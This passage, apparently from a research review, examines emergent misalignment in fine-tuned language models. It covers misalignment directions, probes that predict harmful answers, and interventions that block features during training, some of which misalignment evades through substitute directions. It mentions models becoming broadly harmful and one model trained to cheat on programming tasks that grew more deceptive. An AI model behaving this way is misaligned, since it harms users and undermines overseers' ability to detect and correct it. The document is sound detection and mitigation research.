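Two directions with a low cosine can still affect a model's behavior in the same way. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the model's behavior depends only on the first. Adding (1, 3) then has the same effect as adding (1, −3). The cosine between them is −0.8 because most of their length comes from the second number, which has opposite signs in the two directions.

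*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general terms. For a small steering vector *v*, the change in the model's output is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect, because *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*. Any number of directions can therefore produce the same behavior.

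The argument requires some directions to have no effect on the output. A language model has many more possible output tokens than activation dimensions, so directions with exactly zero effect may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the observation that large models are insensitive to many directions in practice, which would make the equivalence approximate.

They tested it by deriving steering vectors for traits such as politeness and truthfulness in two ways, from a difference of averages and from the direction of greatest variance. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the two vectors for a trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32. Their effects on the trait were similar, always differing by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But two vectors will also have similar effects if neither changes the trait much, so the result is informative only to the extent that both do.

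This complicates the ablation tests too. In the two-number example, ablating the direction (1, 3) from a model that fine-tuning had shifted by (1, −3) would turn the shift into (1.8, −0.6). The first number nearly doubles, which strengthens the effect on behavior, even though both directions affect behavior through that same number. Olmo's directions are probably too close to perpendicular for this to explain its rise in misalignment, but the example shows that models can share a mechanism even when ablation fails to reduce misalignment or makes it worse.

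Haseeb and Tahir tested this more directly by copying attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from fine-tuned models into the original model. They used three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice respectively. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far copying each one moved the original model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such head would be about one in a thousand.

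Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behavior reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Restoring random heads from the same layers gave average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The selected heads therefore contribute to misalignment in all three models, though much less clearly in the medical one.

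Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of the three shared heads in one model with those from another. Depending on the pair of models, the replacements had on average 59% to 119% of the original outputs' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The lowest figure came from putting the medical model's outputs into the financial model, and the highest from putting the sports model's outputs into the medical model. The test used only nine prompts and measured preferences between prepared answers, not freely written ones.

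This exchange is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high cosine because it compares what the components do. However, it covers only advice-trained models with a common starting point, which are the most likely to share a mechanism. Repeating it between an advice-trained and a code-trained model would test whether they also share one, even though their directions are nearly perpendicular.

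## How well one direction predicts which answers go wrong

Misalignment directions identify misaligned models much better than they predict which of those models' answers will be harmful. If misbehavior were mostly movement along one direction, a model's harmful answers should lie further along that direction than its acceptable ones.

### Telling models apart and telling answers apart

Suppose that in the toy model, fine-tuning moves every activation about 5 units along the misalignment direction. The original model's projections lie between 1 and 2, and the fine-tuned model's lie between 6 and 7. Any cutoff between 2 and 6 can tell which model produced a single activation. But if only a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers are harmful, the cutoff also flags the harmless four-fifths. Picking out the harmful answers would require their projections to be closer to 7 than to 6, and we can't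 tell from the size of the overall shift whether they are.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and tries to detect them with a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected the inserted errors with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.993, but it predicted which errors would spoil the final answer with an AUC of only 0.53. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The experiment didn't involve misalignment, but it shows that a probe can detect a disturbance almost perfectly without predicting when it will change the answer.

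### Identifying misaligned models

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* reports that its direction separates aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four of its small models, which corresponds to 229 correct classifications out of 230. The paper compares the original and fine-tuned models' activations on its 115 prompts, before either model has started to answer. Activations are labeled misaligned if they come from the fine-tuned model, regardless of how it then answers.

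The accuracy is the same in every model, although the share of answers with stray code ranged from 37% in Gemma to 66% in Qwen. In Gemma, the direction classifies nearly all of the fine-tuned model's 115 activations as misaligned, but only 43 of the answers contained stray code. Models with a larger separation didn't misbehave more, either. The separation was largest in Gemma, at 614 standard deviations, and smallest in Llama, at 19, where 63% of answers contained stray code.

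As a control, the paper fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and found 50% accuracy and an effect size of zero. It concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data. An effect of exactly zero is suspicious, because the difference between two groups' averages separates the groups at least slightly unless the averages are identical. If the paper used the secure-code model's own difference, the fine-tuning apparently left the activations unchanged, which would make it a poor control.

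Wang and colleagues have better evidence that a direction can identify misaligned models. The average increase in their toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning subjects they examined. Their selection method explains some of this success, because they had ranked latents by how much nine of the misaligned models amplified them. But the ranking did not require the latent to stay low in models fine-tuned on correct data.

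The latent's activation can also rise before misbehavior appears. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the activation increased substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main evaluation but was more deceptive on other tests.

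This makes the latent a promising early warning, but it also means a raised latent doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. The threshold model offers a simple explanation. If 0.1% of benign answers pass the threshold, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to only about 0.5%, which a test with a few hundred answers could easily miss.

Drake and Eberstadt report an AUC of about 0.89 for a classifier that uses their misalignment direction in the base model. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across training runs, and classifiers with shuffled labels performed at chance. They cite this result as evidence that the direction existed before the model learned to be an assistant, but they say little about which examples the classifier separates.

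If the 0.89 measures how well the classifier separates misaligned from aligned answers, it is good but leaves many errors. Suppose a fifth of the answers are misaligned and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Flagging the highest-scoring fifth would then catch about two-thirds of the misaligned answers, and a third of the flagged answers would be harmless. The classifier would also be recognizing misalignment in finished answers, which is easier than predicting it from the prompt.

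### Predicting which training data cause misbehavior

Drake and Eberstadt also used the direction to rank four datasets. After full fine-tuning on each, they measured how steeply the model's error on the training data changed as they moved its activations along the direction. A steep slope means the direction still matters for fitting the data. They also had the training answers rated for how explicitly harmful they were.

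| Training data | Slope | Explicitness of harm | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Sports advice | 0.106 | 66.1 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 48.0 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, but ranking them by explicitness rating does not. Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative because a random ordering of four datasets would match one time in 24, and each figure comes from a single training run. The measurement also requires a fully trained model, and by then it would be easy to sample the model's answers directly.

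Predicting which individual training examples are dangerous would be more useful. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning on insecure code also strengthens harmful features whose directions are close to those of the features being trained. To test this, they took a mixture of secure and insecure code examples, removed the half most similar to the 100 autoencoder latents that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest.

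The filter reduced the number of misaligned answers by 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing a random half instead reduced it to 84, and removing the half that a language model rated most dangerous reduced it to 59. In Gemma 2 9B, the same filter reduced the number from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it to 53.

The 34.5% understates the filter's success, because secure code alone produced 56 misaligned answers in the 2-billion-parameter model. Filtering removed almost all of the excess over that baseline. But the filter may have only separated insecure code from secure code, which would have the same effect without identifying the most dangerous insecure examples. It performed similarly to the language-model filter, which fits this explanation. The method also uses many toxic latents, so its success doesn't show that a single direction would be enough.

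Minegishi and colleagues find that similarity between insecure-code and toxic latents also rises with the number of misaligned answers within the Gemma 2 family, but the pattern doesn't extend to other families. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity of the five models, at 0.30, but gave only 35 misaligned answers. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss had a similarity of 0.17 and gave 81.

### Distance from the training data

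Li and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to predict misbehavior prompt by prompt. They used the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts that had drawn evil answers from a model told to be evil. They tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset.

For each combination, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations at the last prompt token. They measured each test prompt's distance from that average as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The fine-tuned model then answered every test prompt once, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. They sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and compared each bin's distance with its average score.

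The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. For the original models' scores, it was only −0.07, so the pattern comes mainly from fine-tuning. Since the distances come from the original model, researchers could calculate them before any harmful fine-tuning.

Averaging prompts in bins of 20 makes distance look like a much stronger predictor than it is for any one answer. The correlation across bins is 0.73, so distance explains about 53% of the variance between bins, leaving 47% unexplained. Averaging 20 prompts divides the variance from random variation by 20, so for single prompts the unexplained part would be about 20 times larger relative to the explained part. If the relationship is roughly linear, distance then explains only about 5% of the variance between individual answers, a correlation of about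 0.23. The published figure also uses the best layer for each model, although the pattern appears in many layers.

Distance may also partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and such prompts may give a misaligned model more opportunity to be harmful. Li and colleagues found no strong relationship of this kind for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

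The distance result isn't direct evidence against a misalignment direction. Cosine similarity to an average is also a projection onto one direction, apart from scaling. That direction represents what the training prompts have in common, and it may show where misbehavior will occur, while the misalignment direction describes what changes when it does. Li and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the two directions on the 822 prompts, but they compared them only on small changes of wording.

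### Small changes of wording

For that experiment, they made 200 variations of the usual eight questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end, and sampled 30 answers to each variation. Although the additions barely changed the meaning, the average evilness score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. They also tried 100 paraphrases.

The researchers compared three predictors: distance from the training data, projection onto a standard misalignment direction, and a direction in the original model's activations that they fitted by regression to predict the evilness scores on the 822 prompts. They calculated the rank correlations separately for each question, again after grouping, and averaged them.

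| Model and training data | Change | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
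| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance barely works as a predictor here, since a good distance predictor would have a strongly negative correlation. The misalignment direction predicts well in one case and poorly in most of the others, averaging 0.26. The fitted direction does better in all six cases, averaging 0.49.

This is the clearest evidence that the usual misalignment direction is a weak predictor of which answers go wrong. But the best predictor in the experiment is also a single direction. It had an advantage because it was fitted to graded scores, while the standard method uses only the averages of two groups. So the result is stronger evidence against the usual method of finding the direction than against the idea that one direction could predict misbehavior. The correlation doesn't show whether the fitted direction also causes misbehavior.

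Other attempts to predict individual answers also train a classifier. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's latents distinguish between models, and they build a detector that predicts a misaligned answer before the model writes it. They report high accuracy, but the detector combines several latents. They also trained it on equal numbers of aligned and misaligned answers, whereas most misaligned models give far more acceptable answers than harmful ones.

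*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) applies probes to unfinished reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model. When predicting well before the final answer, the probes reach F1 scores of about 50 to 60 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a probe flags with the share of flagged answers that are harmful, so probes scoring in this range miss many harmful answers, wrongly flag many harmless ones, or both.

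Chance also limits any prediction from the prompt alone, because a model can answer the same question harmfully on one run and harmlessly on the next. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, put 350 questions to six misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Every version answered more questions harmfully at least once in ten runs than in a single run. Even the best possible prediction from the prompt could therefore tell us only how often a model will answer a question harmfully.

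### Models told to be evil

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They reason that if it did, a fine-tuned model should behave like one told to be evil. They compared four models in three conditions: after fine-tuning on insecure code, with an instruction to be evil, and with eight evil answers as examples. They used all 2,000 original prompts because they had used an evil instruction to select the 822. The table shows the correlations between distance and evilness.

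| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The pattern is consistent across models only when they are fine-tuned. When models are told to be evil, Olmo and Gemma show strong correlations in opposite directions, which leaves the average near zero (−0.08). Olmo shows the same correlation whether it is fine-tuned or told to be evil, so its pattern may come from the prompts. This could happen if prompts further from the code data also give the model less opportunity to answer harmfully.

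The comparison is good evidence against a simple persona account, in which fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a character that is equally evil everywhere. It doesn't refute an account in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona more in some contexts than in others. An instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, so there is little reason to expect its effect to weaken as prompts become less like the coding tasks, but the effect of a persona learned from those tasks could easily weaken in this way.

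Measuring how much fine-tuning increases activation along the persona direction on each prompt would help separate these accounts. If the increase shrinks with distance and explains the fall in evilness, distance and persona are parts of the same explanation. If evilness still falls with distance among prompts with the same increase, the persona direction doesn't capture something important that affects evilness.

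Weckauff and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a single consistent character. They gave each of their six models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled. The models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those fine-tuned on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never chose it, although they gave a harmful answer at least once in ten runs to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

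The models may still share a direction for harmful behavior. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained to detect harmfulness from one model's activations also worked well on the others. The direction for harmfulness was nearly perpendicular to the direction for how the model described itself. Fine-tuning could therefore make models harmful in a similar way without making them describe themselves in the same way.

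### How far to trust the judge

The judge's errors limit how well any predictor can appear to perform. When Li and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the judge's. A predictor that matched their ratings perfectly would therefore correlate with the judge at about 0.60 on individual answers. The correlation can be higher when scores are averaged over 20 answers, because random errors partly cancel out. This helps explain how distance reached 0.73.

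Consistent biases in the judge's scores don't cancel out. If the judge gives higher evilness scores to blunt answers, a direction that tracks bluntness will seem to predict evil. Two other language models agreed with the judge no better than the human ratings did, with an average rank correlation of 0.60 on 1,000 answers. Some of the disagreement may arise because it is hard to place answers to everyday questions on a 100-point scale of evil.

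Drake and Eberstadt report much better agreement. Their judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers and with a human on all 100 answers checked. Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts like these is easier when few answers are misaligned. If 5% were misaligned, calling every answer aligned would be right 95% of the time. The alignment scores from their judge and GPT-4o also had a correlation of 0.976, which is harder to explain by a low rate of misalignment, though two language models may make the same mistakes.

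Domingues and colleagues avoid the judge in three of their four test formats by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a prepared misaligned answer than to an aligned one. This removes errors in scoring, but the model might never write either answer.

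## What several directions explain that one does not

Blocking several directions during fine-tuning usually prevents more misbehavior than blocking one. When researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, blocking a single direction prevented about two-thirds of the misbehavior in one model, and blocking several prevented almost nine-tenths in a closely related model. But extra directions can also make up for a poor estimate of a single one, so this gain doesn't show that misalignment has several dimensions. Experiments that intervene during training are also harder to interpret because a model may learn to misbehave through another mechanism when the usual one is blocked.

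### Why training finds a general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, or a general one, becoming harmful in general. Soligo's team compared the two in a 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, the general solution has a lower loss, meaning it fits the training data better, and is more stable, meaning small disturbances worsen that fit less. Soligo's team also found a direction for the narrow solution, so models can represent it, but ordinary training tends to produce the general one.

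The best argument for a single general direction is that if one broad change reduces the loss more than a narrow one, training will tend to make that change whether the bad advice is about medicine or money. But the broad change need not be limited to one direction. A model could become broadly harmful through five directions at once and still have a lower loss than a model that is harmful only about medicine.

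Drake and Eberstadt measured the advantage for a single direction by moving the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct along its misalignment direction before any fine-tuning and recording how fast the loss on insecure code changed. The slope was −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction, so moving toward misalignment made the insecure code more probable. However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the advantage has nothing to do with the code being insecure. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no clear advantage, which fits the low misalignment rates of small Qwen models after fine-tuning on code.

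A result from OpenAI suggests that one direction can matter even more widely. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for latents that explain why a model answers the same prompt badly on one attempt and well on another. For each latent, they estimated how much replacing its activity with an average value would change the probability of each answer. They did this for one model with emergent misalignment and another that too readily endorsed users' beliefs.

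Of the latents the researchers tested, the same one had the strongest effect on both misalignment and undesirable endorsement. Adding it raised misalignment by 53% in a model that had shown none, and it raised undesirable endorsement by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature, and in ordinary text it is most active on emotionally charged political argument. This is good evidence that one direction can have a very general effect, but the direction seems to represent extreme or inflammatory language more than malice.

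### Blocking directions while a model learns

In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without them. The researchers then test the model with the ablation switched off. They chose the directions from autoencoder latents and by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. According to Drake and Eberstadt, removing several principal components reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

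Drake and Eberstadt repeated the intervention in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with only one direction, the difference of means. The misalignment rate after training was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% without ablation and 4.4% when they ablated a random direction of equal size. Fine-tuning on secure code gave a rate of 0.0%, so the single direction prevented 66% of the misbehavior. The model still learned to write insecure code, though it did so slightly less often than the random control. The result comes from one training run, but it suggests that a single direction provides most of the benefit of concept ablation.

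Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, found that this kind of benefit may not last. They removed the part of each weight update that would write along a chosen direction, instead of ablating activations. The table compares their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with the figures they list for concept ablation. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

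| Blocked during training on insecure code | Misaligned, % of coherent answers | Insecure code on new coding tasks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Several principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Several autoencoder latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Difference-of-means direction, one epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Difference-of-means direction, two epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| Main component of every weight change, two epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
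| Main component of every weight change, three epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The unblocked model trained for about two epochs, so the fair comparison is with the second row for the difference-of-means direction, where blocking reduced misalignment only from 4.0% to 3.3%. The rate after one epoch was low partly because the model had learned less of the task. Blocking looks more effective if incoherent answers also count, with the rate falling from 59.1% to 9.8%.

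Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then identified the main component of the change that ordinary fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, and trained again with those components blocked. Misalignment was absent for three epochs, while the model wrote insecure code almost as often as before. They describe the component as a single latent factor, but the model has 448 of these matrices, each with its own component. The result therefore doesn't show that blocking one direction in the activations would be enough.

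They attribute the return of misalignment to the model finding new directions for the same persona, but the model may have kept using the old direction. Blocking a weight change stops a matrix from directly writing along the direction, but changes elsewhere can still cause later layers to write along it. Nadaf's results support the second explanation. Removing a set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning gave a misalignment rate of 0.0%, compared with 27.5% for the same number of random directions. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates had no effect.

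The persona directions in Nadaf's experiment overlap with a direction for ordinary assistant behavior, with an average cosine of 0.57, so removing them might prevent misalignment by damaging the assistant in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment with that overlap taken out, and the misalignment rate was still 0.0%, with an average alignment score of 92.4. The original fine-tuned model misbehaved on 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the model with the persona directions removed misbehaved on none. This is the strongest evidence that a small part of the activation space can account for all of the broad misalignment, though that part has more than one dimension.

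### Blocking twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, measured the effect of adding autoencoder latents one after another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and took the 250 latents whose activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most. They kept those that could misalign the original model and repair the misaligned one, then chose the best 20 under a 10% limit on incoherent answers.

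They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty added to the loss. For each latent, the penalty is

λ × max(0, movement toward misalignment)²

where the movement is measured from the original model's activation on the same token, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero as long as a latent stays where it was or moves the other way, so the model remains free to learn anything that doesn't need these 20 latents to change in the misaligned direction.

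Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained only the layers up to the one with the penalty, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Penalizing the latents from the financial model also reduced misalignment for six other datasets, including bad legal advice and code with security holes. The average reduction over the six was 93% at a penalty strength that lowered coherence by 2.7 percentage points, and about 95% at higher strengths.

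Penalizing 20 random latents had no effect, and penalizing the 20 latents that fine-tuning had changed most helped only partly. The choice of latents therefore matters, and a large change in a latent is not enough to make it important.

Misalignment fell as Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalized latents from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalizing only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop seems to depend on having enough latents in the set.

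Training for longer brought the misalignment back. After two epochs with a penalty of moderate strength, about 32% of answers were misaligned, even though the 20 latents had hardly moved. The behavior also returned when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalty, so those layers didn't need to change. The researchers searched the same layer again and found other latents that could control the misbehavior, with average effects about 60% as large as those of the original set. Penalizing these latents too, 100 in total with the originals, kept misalignment lower during long training.

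These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to misbehave through alternative directions, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning uses them. A model may be able to use many more directions than it does when nothing is blocked.

### Several real directions or one measured badly

Twenty latents can be useful even if there is only one true direction. Suppose that each latent's direction has a squared cosine of *c*² with the true one and that their errors are unrelated. Ablating *k* of them together then removes this fraction of a shift along the true direction:

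*kc*² / (1 − *c*² + *kc*²)

If *c*² is one-third, *k* latents remove *k*/(*k* + 2) of the shift. One latent removes 33%, five remove 71%, and 20 remove 91%. Every added latent is another imperfect measurement of the same dimension, but these figures alone could suggest that misalignment has many dimensions.

This explanation fits the sharp drop at 13 latents poorly. In the threshold model with a benign rate of 1%, removing a third of the shift would reduce a 40% misalignment rate to about 17%. The first latent should therefore have the largest effect, and each later one should add less. A late drop fits better if training kept finding substitutes until few were left. That would require several usable directions, though again only when the penalty is applied.

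Several directions are necessary when different answers go wrong in different ways. Suppose, in a toy model where each activation is two numbers, that half of the harmful answers have shifted by (4, 0) and half by (0, 4). The average shift is (2, 2). Ablating that direction turns the first shift into (2, −2) and the second into (−2, 2), so half of each original movement remains. Ablating both of the original directions would remove everything. A better estimate of the average wouldn't help, because the average is already exact.

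Researchers can test whether a set of latents reflects one direction or several by comparing the effect of ablating the set's average with that of ablating every member. If the latents are poor copies of one direction, with equally large and unrelated errors, both ablations remove the same amount of the shift. If different answers depend on different directions, ablating the average leaves misbehavior that ablating the whole set would remove. Researchers should run the comparison on a model after ordinary fine-tuning, because blocking directions during training can create the variety that the test is meant to detect.

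In GPT-4o, different latents caused different kinds of misbehavior, and after whitening, the directions for different harmful datasets had little in common. Covering all the models trained on those datasets will probably take several directions, even if one direction describes most of the change in each model.

### Losing the helpful assistant

Most researchers look for features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the persona work, examined the 1,000 latents that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened most in GPT-4o. Several of these latents made the misaligned models behave well again when the researchers turned them back up.

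The most weakened latent was also the most effective. Restoring it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while each of the other effective latents increased incoherence. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent, and it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant message and on web pages with a clear, instructional tone. Many of the others are associated with giving advice or answering questions.

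Turning the assistant latents down in the original model often did little to misalign it. Turning the toxic persona latents up did misalign it, and turning them down in the misaligned model realigned it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misbehavior and the assistant latents protect against it. If so, a model can become misaligned partly by losing a safeguard, and a direction that represents only the toxic persona would not capture that loss.

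Some of the asymmetry could come from the threshold. Suppose that restoring an assistant latent lowers the tendency toward misbehavior by one standard deviation, and removing it raises the tendency by the same amount. Restoring it would reduce a misaligned model's rate of misbehavior from 20% to about 3%, but removing it would raise a benign model's rate only from 1% to 9%, or from 0.1% to 2%. Selection also contributes, because OpenAI chose the assistant latents for their ability to repair misaligned models, whereas the toxic latents had been screened for their ability to cause misalignment.

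The BLOCK-EM experiments give better evidence that the loss matters. Some of the 20 latents rise during harmful fine-tuning and others fall. Penalizing only the rises or only the falls prevented less misalignment than penalizing both. Randomly swapping which latents counted as rising or falling also made the penalty much less effective. Both kinds of change therefore seem to contribute to misalignment during training.

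A single direction can capture both strengthened and weakened features, because a difference-of-means direction includes the strengthened ones with a positive sign and the weakened ones with a negative sign. If the toxic persona always rises by two units when the assistant persona falls by one, a single direction describes both changes exactly. A second direction is needed only when that ratio differs between answers or models. Researchers could measure the ratio directly, which would be more informative than counting how many latents can steer the model.

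### Five attention heads and one direction

Several parts of a model can also contribute to the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir restored the original behavior of five attention heads in each of their three small Qwen models, and misalignment fell in all three. Readers can also use their measurements to compare this fall with how much the heads contribute to the misalignment direction.

Copying the five heads from a fine-tuned model into the original gives an estimate of how far they turn the activation toward the misalignment direction at layer 23. With heads from the medical model, the cosine with that direction rose by 0.016, compared with 0.076 for the complete fine-tuning, so the heads account for about 22% of the movement. The table compares this share with the fall in misalignment. The fourth column uses the threshold model with an assumed benign rate of 1%.

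| Training data | Misalignment rate, before → after | Misaligned answers removed | Estimated shift removed | Heads' share of movement along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% → 22.9% | 41% | 23% | 22% |
| Financial | 50.7% → 12.5% | 75% | 50% | 48% |
| Sports | 41.7% → 11.1% | 73% | 48% | 52% |

The last two columns agree surprisingly well. If misbehavior depends mainly on movement along one direction, restoring heads that supply half the movement should remove half the shift, and it roughly did. The medical model also fits, because its heads supply less of the movement and restoring them had a smaller effect.

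The close match is partly luck. With a benign rate of 0.1%, the estimated shares of the shift removed would be 16%, 38% and 35%. There are only three models, and the fall in misalignment was measured on nine prompts. For the medical model, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 5.6 to 27.1 percentage points. The two shares come from different interventions, one in the original model and one in the fine-tuned model. However, the medical model ranks below the other two whatever benign rate is assumed, and a one-direction account predicts this kind of agreement.

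Restoring the heads didn't reduce coherence, and the same replacement in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice hardly changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers. The effect is therefore unlikely to be general damage. However, half or more of the movement along the direction comes from parts of the model other than these heads. A single direction can summarize the misbehavior well even when no small group of components produces the misbehavior.

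### Pushing against the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that trying to prevent misalignment during training can increase it. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting its misalignment direction from the activations. On average, 49.7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training.

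They repeated the experiment with three random seeds for training, and the increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points each time. A weaker subtraction, tested with one seed, raised the rate from 24.0% to 37.8%. For each seed, subtracting a random direction of the same size gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, no higher than after ordinary training. In the threshold model, the increase from 24.2% to 49.7% is a further shift of 0.69 standard deviations.

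The likely explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose an activation starts with a projection of 1.2 onto the misalignment direction, and fitting the bad advice requires 6.2. In ordinary training, the weights change until they add the missing 5 units. If an experimenter subtracts 3 units throughout training, the same change in the weights would bring the projection only to 3.2, and the model would fit the data badly. Training therefore changes the weights until they add 8 units, which brings the projection to 6.2 despite the subtraction. When the experimenter stops subtracting, the 8 units remain, and the projection rises to 9.2.

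| Steering during training | Units that the weights learn to add | Projection once steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.2 |
| Subtract 3 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Add 3 | 2 | 3.2 |

The last row is the idea behind preventative steering, a method from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen and colleagues. The method adds the unwanted direction during training. Because the steering already supplies much of what would help the model fit the data, training changes the weights less, and the model behaves better once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt describe their result as the mirror image of this method. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalizing latents gave a better balance than preventative steering between reducing misalignment and learning the training task.

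Compensation also explains why the random directions did no harm. The weights may have learned to cancel the random subtraction too, but there is no reason to expect worse answers from moving further along a direction that has little to do with misbehavior.

The inversion is good evidence that the direction matters for fitting bad medical advice, but it doesn't show that no other direction does. The weights could make up the missing 3 units through a second direction that has the same effect on behavior. Once the subtraction stopped, the two contributions would add up and misalignment would rise just as much. Measuring the projection of the final model's activations onto the original direction would show whether the weights compensated along that direction or through another.

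Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction can be counterproductive when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment supports this for subtraction, but ablation during training works differently. Ablation sets the projection onto the direction to zero no matter how much the weights add, so adding more can't improve the fit, and training doesn't drive the weights to overshoot. The model may still learn to use other directions.

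The available results for ablation are more encouraging. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same bad medical advice while ablating a direction taken from an earlier fine-tuned model's weights. The misalignment rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% instead of rising. The starting rate was low and the model was smaller than the one in the inversion experiment, so the results aren't directly comparable. Running both interventions on the same model would show whether ablation avoids the problem.

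### A change spread over many ranks

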